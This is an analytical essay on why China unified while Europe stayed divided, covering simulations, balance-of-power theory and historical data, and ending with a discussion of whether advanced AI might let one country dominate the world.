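To measure unity, the economists square each state's share of a region's hexagons and add up the squares. The index is 1 if one state holds everything and 0.2 if five equal states share the region. Averaged over 30 runs of the simulation, China's index passes 0.5 after about 300 rounds, or around 500 CE, and is close to 1 by the end. Europe's is still about 0.2 in 1500.

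The simulated maps also look roughly right. In a typical run, Europe in 1500 has a large France, an almost united Iberian peninsula, and states resembling England, Scotland and Ireland. It has several medium-sized powers of similar strength rather than hundreds of tiny ones.

The dates fit less well, because Qin's victory in 221 BCE came some seven centuries before the simulated index passes 0.5. The economists point out that much of the far south was still outside Chinese control when the Han replaced the Qin, and that Yunnan came under Chinese rule only in 1276 CE. This is a fair defence of the model as an account of how China proper came under one government. But Qin's victory had already ended the contest among the Warring States, so the model is little help in judging how much longer those states could have survived.

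The economists then removed the geographical differences one at a time to find out which of them mattered.

| What they changed | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unifies | Stays divided |
| Heat and cold no longer hinder armies | Unifies | More united by 1500, but well behind China |
| All farmland equally productive | Unifies | Stays divided |
| No obstacles from terrain, climate or sea | Unifies | Unifies a few centuries after China |
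| No obstacles, and all farmland equally productive | Unifies | Unifies at about the same pace as China |

They conclude that terrain alone is enough to produce the contrast but isn't necessary, since an unbroken core of productive land in northern China has the same effect. The first claim follows from the run with equal farmland, which looks almost the same as the original. The second holds only for the order in which the two regions unified. With the obstacles gone, China still unified first because its best land lies close together, but Europe then unified too, under an empire from the east, so the obstacles were needed to keep Europe divided.

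That run also doesn't show which obstacles affected the outcome. Removing them made the sea as easy to cross as a plain and also stopped all secession, because the chance of secession depends on the obstacle score.

### Rome, and where the conquerors came from

The simulation also bears on why nobody rebuilt Rome's empire. In one set of runs, the economists began with the political map of 250 CE, when Rome still ruled much of Europe and China had split into three kingdoms, and added random crises that could break states up. When the Roman Empire collapsed, it never came back, while each collapse in China led to a new unification. In another set, they gave Europe an empire the size of Charlemagne's and split China into seven states, and China still ended up more united. This agrees with Scheidel's view that Europe's division after Rome was robust, though he explains it mainly by taxes and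 nobles.

Rome's original rise is harder to reproduce, and the ordinary runs never produce anything like it. Adding either richer harvests around the Mediterranean or a military advantage for Rome didn't change that. Adding both produced larger Mediterranean empires, but these didn't regularly extend beyond the Alps. So land that favours division doesn't rule out conquest by a state with unusual advantages.

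In the baseline model, the simulated Chinese empires all began in the Central Plain or in two plains along the Yangtze. None began in the north-west, where Qin had its base. That region produced empires only after the economists added the steppe and the soft, easily farmed soil of the loess plateau to the model. The baseline model therefore gets the result right for China but not the kind of place the first unifier came from.

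### Africa and the Americas

The simulation does badly outside Eurasia. It fills sub-Saharan Africa with large states, but the economists say no large farming state outside Ethiopia lasted long there before 1500. In the Americas, it puts empires in Argentina and the eastern United States, but the strongest states were in Mexico, Central America and the Andes.

Both errors come partly from the crop data. The estimates exaggerate yields in hot countries, and the model assumes that farmers throughout the Americas could grow maize from the start. But maize spread slowly from Mexico, and people in the middle Ohio Valley seem to have started eating it only around 900 CE. The data also leave out guano, an excellent fertiliser that farmers in the Andes had.

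After the economists lowered African yields and delayed the first conquests there by 750 years, the map looked much more like the historical one. Accounting for maize and guano did the same for the Americas. Neither change affected the results for Europe and China.

These corrections are reasonable, but the economists made them after seeing the errors, so they can't count as successful predictions. They also raise the question of what the model would have shown for Eurasia if its crop data had been wrong there. But when the economists tried other measures of farmland and other rules for starting wars, China always unified faster. The model also matches history in producing large states in northern India and the Middle East and small ones in South-East Asia.

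### What thirty runs can show

Hui objects that geographical theories make the outcome look inevitable when much of it depended on events. A simulation with random wars can partly answer this objection, because it shows how often chance would have produced a different outcome. In these runs, it never produced a united Europe or a China that stayed divided.

Thirty runs is a small sample, however. If a united Europe had a 5% chance of emerging in each run, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of never seeing it in thirty. The narrow bands the economists draw around their results can also mislead, because they show how precisely thirty runs measure the average, not how far a single history can differ from it.

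The probabilities also depend on the simulations' rules, which leave out most of what Hui and Waltz wrote about. States can't choose their targets, form alliances or bargain. They can't reform, so a hexagon adds the same strength to an army whether a reformer like Shang Yang or a tax contractor governs it. They also can't learn from war, although Hoffman thinks constant fighting in Europe improved weapons and organisation. The economists say even a little strategic thinking would make the simulations too large to compute.

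They expect alliances would strengthen their results. Europe had several centres of similar strength that could combine against a conqueror. In China, they argue, a large northern state formed early and left the others with little choice but to join it, so an alliance against it was probably never workable. This fits the third century CE, when the kingdoms of Shu and Wu allied against Wei but couldn't hold out once Wei had recovered and could draw on the northern plain.

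The geographic view doesn't fit the centuries before Qin united China. Coalitions stopped Chu, Wei and Qi in turn, and the system lasted for more than 400 years on the same flat land, with several strong states on the northern plain for most of that time. Geography may have made it easier for a later dynasty to reunite China than for Qin to unite it.

### The steppe as a maker of empires

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, has argued that China's early and lasting unification needs explaining more than Europe's division does. Turchin (2009), in *A theory for formation of large empires*, attributes that unification to the grasslands north of China. Nomads there were expert horsemen who could raid farming country and retreat where no army could follow.

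A nomad ruler had trouble living off his own people. Herders could fight or move away when he tried to tax them, and livestock can't be stored like grain. To support a large organisation, he had to take wealth from farmers by raiding them, demanding tribute or controlling trade routes. A larger farming state had more wealth to take but was harder to frighten, so the nomads had to combine in greater numbers. The farmers then needed a larger state to resist them. Turchin notes that great nomad confederations often rose at about the same time as great Chinese dynasties. The Xiongnu, for example, rose with the Qin and Han, and the Turks with the Sui and Tang.

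He tested this by looking at where empires began. More than sixty empires before 1800 controlled at least a million square kilometres, nearly twice the area of France. Over 90% of them arose in or next to the belt of dry land that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. He counts fifteen full or partial unifications of China, fourteen of which began in the north. The exception is the Ming dynasty, founded in 1368.

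The pattern is striking, but the dry belt also passes close to the Nile, Mesopotamia, the Indus and the Yellow River, where farming states developed much earlier, so empires might have grown there even without nomads. Measuring empires by area also favours dry regions, since a ruler can easily add a great deal of thinly populated land. The first Chinese unification came too early for the theory in its simplest form, because the Xiongnu formed their great confederation only around 209 BCE, twelve years after Qin's victory. Qin had fought smaller groups on its frontier before that, but it built its strength mainly in wars against other farming states.

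Later simulations added dates to the theory. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) modelled how intense warfare spreading from the steppe might favour customs that help large groups cooperate. Bennett's *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022) credits this model with explaining up to 65% of the variation in where large states stood over three thousand years, but criticises it for starting steppe pressure everywhere in 1500 BCE and missing the sharp growth of states after 600 BCE.

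In Bennett's model, mounted warfare begins north of the Black and Caspian Seas around 1000 BCE and spreads from tribe to tribe, and very large states then appear in different regions at roughly the right times. However, he entered the places and dates of several advances in farming and transport by hand, so some of the agreement with history comes from his inputs. His states also break up from within when the warrior class outgrows the land that supports it and splits into factions, so pressure from nomads can make a state larger without making it last.

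### One frontier or several

Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) argue in *Unified China and Divided Europe* that the direction of outside threats mattered as much as their size. Before 1800, every major invasion of China came from the north, because mountains, rainforest and ocean protected its other sides. Europe faced Vikings from the north, Arabs and Berbers from the south, and nomadic Huns, Magyars and Mongols from the east.

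Their model reduces a continent to a line with people spread evenly along it. A threat arrives at one or both ends and weakens as it moves inland. Each state chooses a capital and pays for an army whose strength falls with the square of the distance from that capital. An army twice as strong costs four times as much. If governments leave too many people unprotected, a revolution breaks out.

Suppose two states divide the line and a strong enemy threatens only the left end. The state on the left has to hold off the enemy and guard against its neighbour with half the continent's taxes, and it may run out of money. An empire could put its capital in the same place, raise the same army and pay for it with the whole continent's taxes.

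An empire threatened at both ends has to defend two distant frontiers from one capital. A simplified example shows when this becomes too great a burden. It assumes that the defenders need a strength of 1 at each end, and it leaves out the resources two states would use against each other. The empire has its capital in the middle, while two states sharing the same territory each have theirs a quarter of the way in. Their armies travel half as far to the frontier, so they lose only a quarter as much strength on the way.

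If an army loses 2.5 units of strength over half the continent, the empire needs a strength of 3.5 at its capital, which costs 3.5², or about 12. The two states need only about 1.6 each, at a combined cost of a little over 5. If an army loses only 0.25 over the same distance, the empire's cost is about 1.6 and the two states' combined cost is about 2.3. So threats from several sides favour several states only where distance weakens armies a great deal, as it did before modern transport.

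To test the theory on China, Ko and colleagues used records of nomad attacks and of whether China was united in each decade from 220 BCE to 1839. The chance of unity was 1.2 percentage points lower in the decade of an attack, but an attack in the previous decade raised it by about 2 points. The net gain of under 1 point builds up over time because a China that is united in one decade usually stays united in the next. In the long run, one more attack per decade goes with a 6.3-point higher chance of unity, or 8.3 points in a version that also lets unity affect the number of attacks. Attacks averaged 2.5 per decade.

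The result supports the theory, but the exact figures are unreliable. The small net gain is the difference between two larger, uncertain estimates, and the long-run figure is that gain multiplied by about eight. Ko and colleagues tried using droughts and floods to isolate attacks unrelated to Chinese politics, which raised the estimate to 20 points. They warn against relying on that number, because bad weather could have affected China's unity in other ways, such as by ruining harvests. The records begin the year after Qin's victory, so they can be used only to test explanations of why China stayed united or reunited.

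The location of China's capitals is simpler evidence. In 84% of the years between 221 BCE and 1911 when China was united, its capital was either Beijing or Chang'an, which is in the north-west. Both cities were near the dangerous frontier and far from the richest farmland.

Ko and colleagues rely on narrative for Europe because they have only one count of its states per century. They blame attacks from several directions for the fall of the western Roman Empire and the decline of Charlemagne's. The explanation is doubtful for at least one part of that decline, the division of Charlemagne's empire among his grandsons in 843, because the paper's own list of invasions shows the Magyars reaching Germany only in 907. The raids may still have made the empire harder to reunite.

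Eastern Europe fits the theory better. From the fifteenth century its states faced one strong enemy, the Ottoman Empire. Ko and colleagues cite Murat Iyigun, who found that the Ottoman threat reduced wars among Europeans there and that the region's states became fewer and larger.

The theory can't explain why the number of states in Europe kept rising after outside attacks became less frequent, from 61 in 900 to 114 in 1300. Ko and colleagues accept this, and suggest that early division allowed independent cities and a powerful Church to develop, which then kept Europe divided. In China, repeated unification gave dynasties time to perfect the examinations that tied leading families to the central government. On this account, frontiers helped to start each region's pattern of division or unification, which institutions later sustained.

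Ko and colleagues also argue that unity left China more exposed when its defences failed. An empire without rivals can save money by protecting only as much territory as it must, while competing states keep larger armies that also guard against outsiders. China's population fell by about a third between 1223 and 1292, during and after the Mongol conquest. They count only one comparable Europe-wide collapse after the fall of Rome, the Black Death. Old population figures are unreliable, partly because officials lost track of people during wars, but China's losses were clearly enormous.

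The steppe matters much less in the hexagon simulation. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues let armies move more easily across the grasslands, and then adjusted the output of the land there to suit herding, China unified only slightly faster each time. But their simulation doesn't produce anything like the Mongol Empire, so its Chinese states never face the kind of enemy that, according to Turchin and Ko, pushed them to unite.

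## How often systems of states ended in domination, and after how long

Geography looks less decisive in a wider set of cases, and it had no consistent effect across the ancient and non-European systems in the book. Kaufman and colleagues judge that the Sumerian city-states, on the open plain of southern Mesopotamia, resisted absorption into empires about as well as the cities of mountainous Greece did. Mountains didn't stop the Medes from uniting in Iran, though they may have kept the Greeks apart.

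The book belongs to a joint project to test balance-of-power theory outside Europe. Scholars built the theory to explain European history, so European cases can't show that it holds elsewhere. The project's nine members, who included Hui, Eckstein and Deudney, also published an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007). In it, they conclude from eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years that systems of states have no general tendency toward balance.

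### Eight studies outside modern Europe

The project counted a system as dominated if one state controlled most of it, as Rome did. It defined hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy, so a system became more hegemonic as more of its members lost control of their foreign policy. It counted tribes and confederacies as members if they acted independently, especially if they had their own armed forces.

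The rule for balancing was stricter. A state counted as balancing only if it was trying to stop a power that might come to dominate the whole system. If it allied with that power against a local enemy, it counted as bandwagoning, however good its reasons. The team also looked for failed attempts at balancing, because the theory could be right about how states behave but wrong about the result.

| System | Years studied | What happened |
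|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Assyria dominated the region by about 700 and fell in 612 |
| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BCE | The Greeks beat off Persia in 480–479 |
| India | About 600–232 BCE | The Mauryan dynasty ruled most of the subcontinent by about 260 |
| China | 656–221 BCE | Qin unified it |
| Mediterranean (two studies) | Roman Republic | Rome had broken the eastern kingdoms by 168 BCE |
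| Americas | 1400–1800 CE | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, which Spain conquered |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China usually led, but Korea, Japan and Vietnam survived as states |

Domination is the usual outcome. It took 435 years in China and about 340 in India, counting from the start of the period each study covers. In the eastern Mediterranean it took little more than a century, from the three-way balance of about 280 BCE to 168 BCE. These figures are rough, because Indian states existed before 600 BCE and historians could date a kingdom's dominance decades earlier or later.

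Greece is the main exception, though only for a while. Its leading cities kept their independence for 141 years after driving Persia out, until Philip II of Macedon, a kingdom on the northern edge of the Greek world, defeated Athens and Thebes in 338 BCE. During that time Persia got some of what it wanted by paying one Greek side against another, and in 386 BCE its king dictated a general peace.

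The eight studies are not all independent tests, because two deal with Rome and China appears in both its ancient and its later form. Large empires also leave more inscriptions, archives and ruins than leagues of small states, so historians know more about the systems that one state came to dominate. The classification is also broad. It puts Qin's conquest, which ended the state of Chu, in the same category as Ming China's leadership of East Asia, which Korea survived.

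Even so, the result is bad for Waltz, because a claim about every age needs only a few clear failures to be in trouble.

### Administration and outsiders

Kaufman and colleagues give reasons besides buck-passing why balancing fails. States often can't tell which rival is the real danger. Copying the leader's reforms is harder than Waltz supposed, because powerful people at home resist reforms that take away their money and privileges.

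Wohlforth and colleagues give most weight to two conditions that make one state likely to dominate. The first is that it can govern the places it conquers well enough for them to add to its strength, which is close to Hui's argument about self-strengthening reform. The second is that no new powers enter the system from outside. This condition comes from the German historian Ludwig Dehio, who thought Europe's balance had lasted because new powers on its edges, above all Russia and the United States, kept joining.

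An expanding empire can create its own opponents. As it takes over its neighbours, it reaches tribes that nobody in the system had paid attention to, and its pressure gives them a reason to form states of their own. In Turchin's account, nomads and farmers drove each other to unite in much the same way.

But a newcomer may itself come to dominate. Macedon did so in Greece, coming from the edge of the Greek world, as did Rome in the eastern Mediterranean, coming from the west, and the Manchus in China, coming from the north-east. New powers make the current leader less likely to dominate, but they don't clearly reduce the chance that some state will. Today's system covers the whole world, so no power can join from outside, though existing states can still grow into great powers.

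Two ideas in the later book come from Stuart Kaufman's 1997 work on the ancient Middle East. Empires become larger and more stable when their rulers find better ways to govern them, and people attached to a local identity resist an empire more fiercely. Assyria struggled both to govern Babylonia and to overcome local resistance there. It tried ruling through local kings and through Assyrian princes, and in 689 BCE it sacked Babylon. In 612 BCE the Babylonians and the Medes destroyed the Assyrian capital.

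The region's conventional dates give a sense of how much the length of a plural period can vary:

- The Sumerian city-states lasted about 550 years, until Sargon of Akkad conquered them around 2330 BCE. His empire survived for less than two centuries.
- Egypt, the Hittites, Babylonia and a few other great powers shared the region from about 1500 to 1200 BCE. That system ended in a general collapse, and no member conquered the rest.
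- After Assyria fell in 612, Babylonia, Media, Lydia and Egypt divided the region among themselves. Persia had conquered all four by 525, after only 87 years.

The last period was the shortest, which fits the idea that skill in governing accumulates. Persia could build on provinces, roads and tax offices that earlier empires had left. Three periods are too few to establish a trend, though, and Persia also had an unusually able conqueror in Cyrus.

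### What remains of balance-of-power theory

In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), Daniel Nexon, a political scientist at Georgetown University, reviews four books on the subject, including the one by Kaufman and colleagues. He finds that the books give strong grounds for rejecting the view that balance is the "normal condition" of international politics. He also notes that realists, who make up most of the theory's defenders, agree less and less about what balancing is.

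Nexon separates three kinds of theory that often share a name. Balance-of-power theory proper holds that systems of independent states tend toward equilibrium. A theory of power balances explains why power is evenly spread at a particular time and place, whatever the cause. A theory of balancing explains why states arm or form alliances against a stronger one, whether or not those efforts succeed.

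If Hui is right that France and the Habsburgs held each other back largely through bad finances, early modern Europe's balance of power owed little to balancing. In China, an alliance beat Qin in 247 BCE but fell apart soon afterwards, so balancing did not produce a lasting balance. Evidence against the first kind of theory does not refute the other two.

It also makes the dispute over "soft" balancing against the United States less contentious. A study of how states resist a stronger one can reasonably include votes in the United Nations. But those votes are no evidence that the system is returning to equilibrium, so they don't support the older theory. In a later blog post, *Realism and the Great Balance of Power Debate*, Nexon accepts that Russia and China have both done some balancing. He adds that most balancing doesn't look like the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914.

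### East Asia at 25-year intervals

Case studies can show how one state came to dominate, but they are a poor guide to how often it happened, because scholars choose the cases. David Wilkinson, a political scientist, tried to avoid this problem by recording the distribution of power across whole regions at fixed intervals. *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850* (Wilkinson 1999) covers East Asia every 25 years, for a total of 116 readings. The region includes China, Korea, Mongolia, Tibet and much of South-East Asia.

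| Distribution of power | Readings |
|---|---|
| Universal empire: one state covers the system | 12 |
| Hegemony: one great power oversees states that keep their internal autonomy | 11 |
| Unipolarity: one great power among states that it doesn't control | 34 |
| Two great powers | 14 |
| Three great powers | 11 |
| More than three great powers | 32 |
| No great powers, only small states | 2 |

One power stood above the rest in 57 readings, and two or more great powers shared the system in another 57. Wilkinson concludes that the data support neither the view that multipolarity is normal nor the view that hegemony or empire is. He had reached a similar conclusion about India. These findings count against Waltz, but also against Gilpin, who wrote that the recurrent pattern in every known civilisation was for one state to unify the system.

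If each reading stands for 25 years, East Asia's thirteen periods without a single leading power lasted about 113 years on average. Each ended when a leading power emerged. The longest spans the readings from 750 to 300 BCE, or about 475 years, and includes most of the contest that Qin eventually won. Seven of the thirteen were short, appearing in only one reading.

In 1449, for example, the Oirat Mongols captured the Ming emperor, and Wilkinson counts two great powers in 1450. But the Oirats couldn't take fortified cities, and an assassin killed their leader in 1455. By 1475 the Ming were again the only great power. Wilkinson also ranks the Manchus beside the Ming in 1625, but they took Beijing in 1644 and were the only great power by 1650.

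The fourteen periods under one leading power were just as fragile, averaging about 102 years, though the record may not cover the whole of the first and last. In *After Polarity*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, Kopalyan (2014) studies what follows when a system stops having a single great power. In Wilkinson's readings, two great powers followed in seven cases out of thirteen, three in one case, and more than three in three cases. In the other two, the system broke up into small states with no great power, the outcome that most interests Kopalyan. Domination in East Asia therefore usually ended with the rise of one strong rival, which often soon took over the leading position.

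Counting periods instead of readings at fixed dates gives a similar result. *The Far Eastern World Political System*, a chapter covering the region from about 1000 BCE, finds eight unipolar periods, more than any other type.

### One great power among independent states

A system can be unipolar and still be far from unified. Wilkinson codes 225 CE as unipolar, although the kingdoms of Wei, Shu and Wu were then fighting over China. He also codes 1500 as unipolar, when the Ming ruled all of China proper but Siam, Laos and several Burmese states were independent, and Vietnam was a vassal mostly in name.

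The help that the leading power gave its weaker neighbours also changed. Champa, a kingdom in what is now central and southern Vietnam, lost its northern half to the Vietnamese kingdom of Dai Viet in 1402. Champa appealed to the Ming, who told Dai Viet to leave it alone and sent ships and an ultimatum in 1404. In 1407 the Ming conquered Dai Viet, and Champa got its land back.

Vietnam had recovered its independence by 1428. When it invaded Champa again in 1471, the Ming did nothing because they wanted good relations with Vietnam. Vietnam kept Champa's capital and about four-fifths of its territory. The number of great powers in the region had not changed, but Champa could no longer keep any large promise or enforce one made to it.

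For judging whether powers with different values could trade with each other, the 34 unipolar readings count as neither rivalry nor domination. Most of the region's states still ran their own affairs, so they had something to bargain with, but their safety depended on decisions in Beijing or Nanjing. Only 12 of the 116 readings, about 10%, show a universal empire, and even that label is a little loose, since Wilkinson applies it to 1350, when Tibet and Cambodia were independent and the ruling Yuan dynasty was about to collapse.

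Coders can reasonably disagree about cases like these, as they do about the present. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* counts China, Russia and the United States as today's great powers, and notes that other scholars count only one or two. Specialists disagree even though every army's budget is now either published or estimated by intelligence agencies, so the counts for 600 BCE must be fairly uncertain.

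The interval between readings affects the results even more than the labels do. Qin's empire lasted only from 221 to 206 BCE, so the most famous unification in Chinese history falls between two readings. Wilkinson records a hegemony in 225 and two great powers in 200, when the Xiongnu rivalled the new Han dynasty. Using only every fourth reading, or one per century, leaves four periods without a leading power and raises their average length from 113 years to 375, because it misses most of the short periods.

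### Systems that outsiders absorbed

Many systems ended when a larger one absorbed them. Wilkinson lists eighteen civilisations that had at least one city of 10,000 people and a political and military network separate from everyone else's. Egypt and Mesopotamia collided in Syria and merged around 1500 BCE, and the system they formed later absorbed fourteen of the others. Norman and English invaders brought Ireland into it in the twelfth century, for instance, and European traders and navies brought in Indonesia after 1511. The last to be absorbed was a group of states in south-western Ethiopia, which the Ethiopian empire conquered in the 1890s. Only the Mississippian towns of North America were never absorbed, because they had already collapsed.

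Many states lost their independence in these absorptions even though no member of their own system had dominated it. The absorptions also make it harder to say how long systems last when left to themselves, since East Asia or India might have gone on alternating for many more centuries.

The number of independent political units has generally declined, and some scholars have projected that decline forward to a single world state. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that about 600,000 independent communities, most of them villages, existed some three thousand years ago, and he projected a world state around the year 2300. Rein Taagepera, a political scientist who measured the sizes of empires over five thousand years, got a date closer to 3800.

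Part of the difference comes from what they counted. Carneiro counted a village the same as an empire. Taagepera weighted states by size, using an "effective number" equal to one divided by the sum of the states' squared shares. This is the inverse of the index that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used for their simulated maps. Suppose one state has half of the world and 500 tiny ones share the rest equally. The simple count is 501 and the effective number is about 4. If the tiny states merge into 100, the simple count falls by about four-fifths, but the effective number hardly changes.

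Carneiro's early date depends at least as much on the shape of the curve. If the number of political units kept falling at the steady percentage rate that took it from 600,000 to today's 200 or so, it would not reach one until about the year 4000, so his date requires the decline to speed up. Since 1945 the number of states has risen instead. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, mostly because colonies became independent. Kaufman and colleagues, following the political scientist Robert Jackson, credit that change partly to the norm of national self-determination. Neither curve shows that the number must fall to one, and both dates deserve little confidence.

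### The chance of lasting another century

A rough estimate of durability can come directly from the two best-known cases. Together, China's 435 years and Europe's 531 so far make one unification in 966 years of division. If the risk is the same every year, the annual rate is 1/966, or about 0.1%. The chance that a system lasts *t* years is then

*e*^(−*t*/966).

For a century, that gives about 90%. Half of all systems would still be plural after 670 years.

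One unification in 966 years is very little evidence for estimating the rate. If the true rate implied an average of 5.6 unifications over that period, there would still be a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none, and if it implied an average of only 0.025, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one. These limits give a 95% interval of about 56% to 99.7% for a system's chance of surviving a century.

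At the same rate, Europe's system of states would have had a 58% chance of lasting as long as it has. Its survival alone therefore doesn't indicate that its underlying odds were better than China's.

If advanced AI greatly sped up growth and invention, unification might come ten times as fast. The central estimate of a system's chance of lasting a century would then fall to about 36%, with an interval from 0.3% to 97%, and half of all systems would end within 67 years. The factor of ten is only an illustration, but it shows that faster change could turn a risk small enough to ignore over a century into a large one.

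The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Scholars compare China and Europe because one unified and the other did not, so the count of one unification follows from how they chose the pair. If Napoleon had won, the count would be two, or scholars would have chosen a different pair. Adding other systems changes the answer more than any dispute about starting dates does.

| What is counted | Unifications | Years of division | Chance of lasting a century |
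|---|---|---|---|
| China from 656 BCE and Europe | 1 | 966 | 90% |
| China from 770 BCE and Europe | 1 | 1,080 | 91% |
| The first pair, plus the eastern Mediterranean (280–168 BCE) and Japan (1467–1590) | 3 | 1,201 | 78% |
| East Asia in Wilkinson's readings, if only a universal empire counts | 5 | 1,475 | 71% |
| East Asia in Wilkinson's readings, if any single leading power counts | 13 | 1,475 | 41% |

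The third row is also affected by selection, since the two cases it adds are well known because they ended in domination. Wilkinson's readings avoid this problem, but they cover only one region, which may have unified more often than most because it lies beside the steppe. The last row shows how quickly a single leader emerged, which is a much weaker outcome than unification. The premodern record seems to support a survival rate of 70% to 90% per century for systems of separate states, with wide error on both sides.

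The assumption of a constant risk is also doubtful. Wilkinson reports about 170 states in northern China in 722 BCE, ten of them more important than the rest and roughly equal. By the fourth century BCE, seven major states dominated. Conquering 170 states takes much longer than conquering six, so the risk of unification was probably very low at first and much higher near the end. A system that has long been divided may be safe because no state has conquered many others, or it may be only a few conquests away from unification.

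The risk of domination has also changed between eras. In East Asia, there was no single leading power in 56 of the 92 readings before 1275, but in only 3 of the 24 from 1275 onward. Anyone in 1275 who relied on the earlier average would have expected far more division than followed.

It is also unclear whether modern technology has raised or lowered the rate. In farming societies, a conqueror who took land took most of the wealth with it. Kaufman and colleagues describe a dispute over whether that still holds. Stephen Brooks argues that conquest now costs more than it brings in, while Peter Liberman argues that it can still be profitable. Railways and aircraft have made distance less of a protection, but nuclear weapons have made attacking a great power far more dangerous.

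Kaufman's work on administration suggests that the risk of domination may come in bursts. Rulers who find a much better way to govern or communicate can expand their empires quickly until others catch up or the new methods reach their limits. An average over many centuries would then overstate the risk in most of them and understate it just after such a change.

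## The case that advanced AI would let one power dominate

Kaufman's idea that empires grow in bursts, when rulers find a much better way to govern, fits advanced AI well. AI could give one state the equivalent of far more officials and soldiers than its population could supply. It could also let that state's economy pull away from the others before they agreed on a response. Most versions of the argument assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems well beyond today's that can do nearly all the work people do.

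### Officials, soldiers and distance

A conqueror needs officials to run the territory it takes, as Qin had. Training a civil service takes a generation, and local elites want something in return for helping. If AI systems could assess taxes, keep registers and settle disputes, a government could run as many copies of a good one as its computers allowed. It would not need to reward these systems with estates, and they would have no relatives to favour.

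Automated forces would remove a similar limit on armies. The king of Wei and the Roman republic had reason to fear their own generals. A ruler whose drones and robots obeyed him directly would have less to fear from a successful commander, though he would have to trust whoever built and trained the machines.

Rival states could have the same tools. In Hui's theory, a state can conquer the others only if it reforms and they don't, so AI officials that every state can buy give none of them an advantage in the contest. They may still make a conquest last longer. A state that runs on software might be even easier to absorb than Qin's well-administered rivals were, if the winner only has to change the instructions.

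Distance would also protect states less. A cyberattack is just as effective from across an ocean, and machines that repair and supply themselves would need fewer convoys. Ko and colleagues' model suggests that one empire could then defend a continent more cheaply than two states. But drones, fuel and spare parts would still have to travel, so distance would probably remain an obstacle, though a smaller one.

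### A lead that grows faster than a coalition

Europe's land powers usually combined against a state only when it was already close to hegemony, and their coalitions took years to assemble. Such a late response works if the state's remaining rise to hegemony is slow.

Suppose one power produces 30% of the world's output and grows by 50% a year, while everyone else together grows by 10%. After *t* years, the ratio of its output to theirs is

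(30/70) × (1.5/1.1)^*t*.

The leader passes half of world output after about 2.7 years and 90% after about 10 years. Qin took 99 years to get from its first reforms to roughly half the territory in its system. Land and output are different measures, but that matters little when the gap is between three years and a century.

The result depends on the difference between the two growth rates. If the others could grow by 30% a year, they would have about twice as long.

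| Years | Leader's share if the rest grow 10% a year | Leader's share if the rest grow 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 52% | 40% |
| 6 | 73% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 64% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 88% |

In the first case, the other countries' output would also have grown 2.6-fold by the tenth year. They would be richer than ever, and nobody would have taken anything from them. It is hard to say when they should have formed a coalition or what it should have demanded.

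Output is also an imperfect measure of usable strength. A country with 52% of world output might have far fewer than half the world's soldiers and warships, and nuclear weapons can protect a state from a far richer enemy. The three-state model, in which any state with over half of all resources wins, leaves out both of these factors.

### Outgrowing the world without war

Tom Davidson examines this route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative and tentative. He argues that output has grown roughly exponentially for most of modern history, so two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, a country could turn output into more workers by building computers and robots. Those workers would produce more output, which could be used to build still more workers, so the growth rate itself would rise.

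Under those conditions the larger economy grows faster because it is larger. Davidson uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

in which a country's growth rate at any moment is *k* times its output. Take two countries that start with 60 and 40 units and growth rates of 6% and 4%. The larger one's share rises from 60% to 69% after ten years, 86% after fifteen and 93% after sixteen. By the seventeenth year the equation gives it infinite output, so the equation can describe a real economy only until something runs short. He also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

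Trade makes it harder for the leading country to dominate. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow without trading with other countries, they could trade with one another and outgrow it. To dominate, a country therefore needs more than half of world output, or enough partners to reach half.

The essay treats both as possible. The United States and its allies already have more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (The calculation presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, taking it from 1:3 to 8:3, since eight times a 25% share would exceed 100%.) But Britain is an awkward precedent because it never came near half of world output, and Germany and the United States caught up by adopting its methods.

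No country can make everything it needs, and chips alone depend on suppliers in many countries. Forethought supposes that ending trade might cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. The leader could accept a few bad months in return for permanent dominance, or use the threat of leaving to get better terms. But this result depends on everyone losing equally. If a leader with 60% of total output kept only a third of its own while the others, still trading among themselves, kept two thirds of theirs, its share would drop to 43%.

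Another objection is that dominance sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 join to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join in the first place, much as state B does in the three-state model. Davidson replies that a single country has a government to stop its own majority from breaking away, and that an alliance of democracies may trust its members not to split. The first reply is convincing, but the second is weaker, since the Greek states that helped Rome against Philip also thought they and Rome were on the same side.

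The historical record on coalitions mostly supports the argument. A country that grows rich by trading across an ocean resembles the leading sea powers, which attracted more allies than enemies. It would also avoid the costs that Gilpin thought would exhaust a conqueror, because it would have no resentful provinces to govern. The essay leaves out the possibility that other states would attack to stop the leader, so it covers only half of what balance-of-power theory predicts.

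### Copying the leader

The objection that worries Davidson most is that followers can copy the leader. China and Japan grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology that others had developed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing time, and that alone made it easier for others to build similar systems.

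Trade would spread technology further. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn most by selling their services abroad. An AI built in California might teach German workers to make robots in existing factories, and the next generation of robots would then be built in Germany too. Companies competing for these contracts would resist attempts to stop them.

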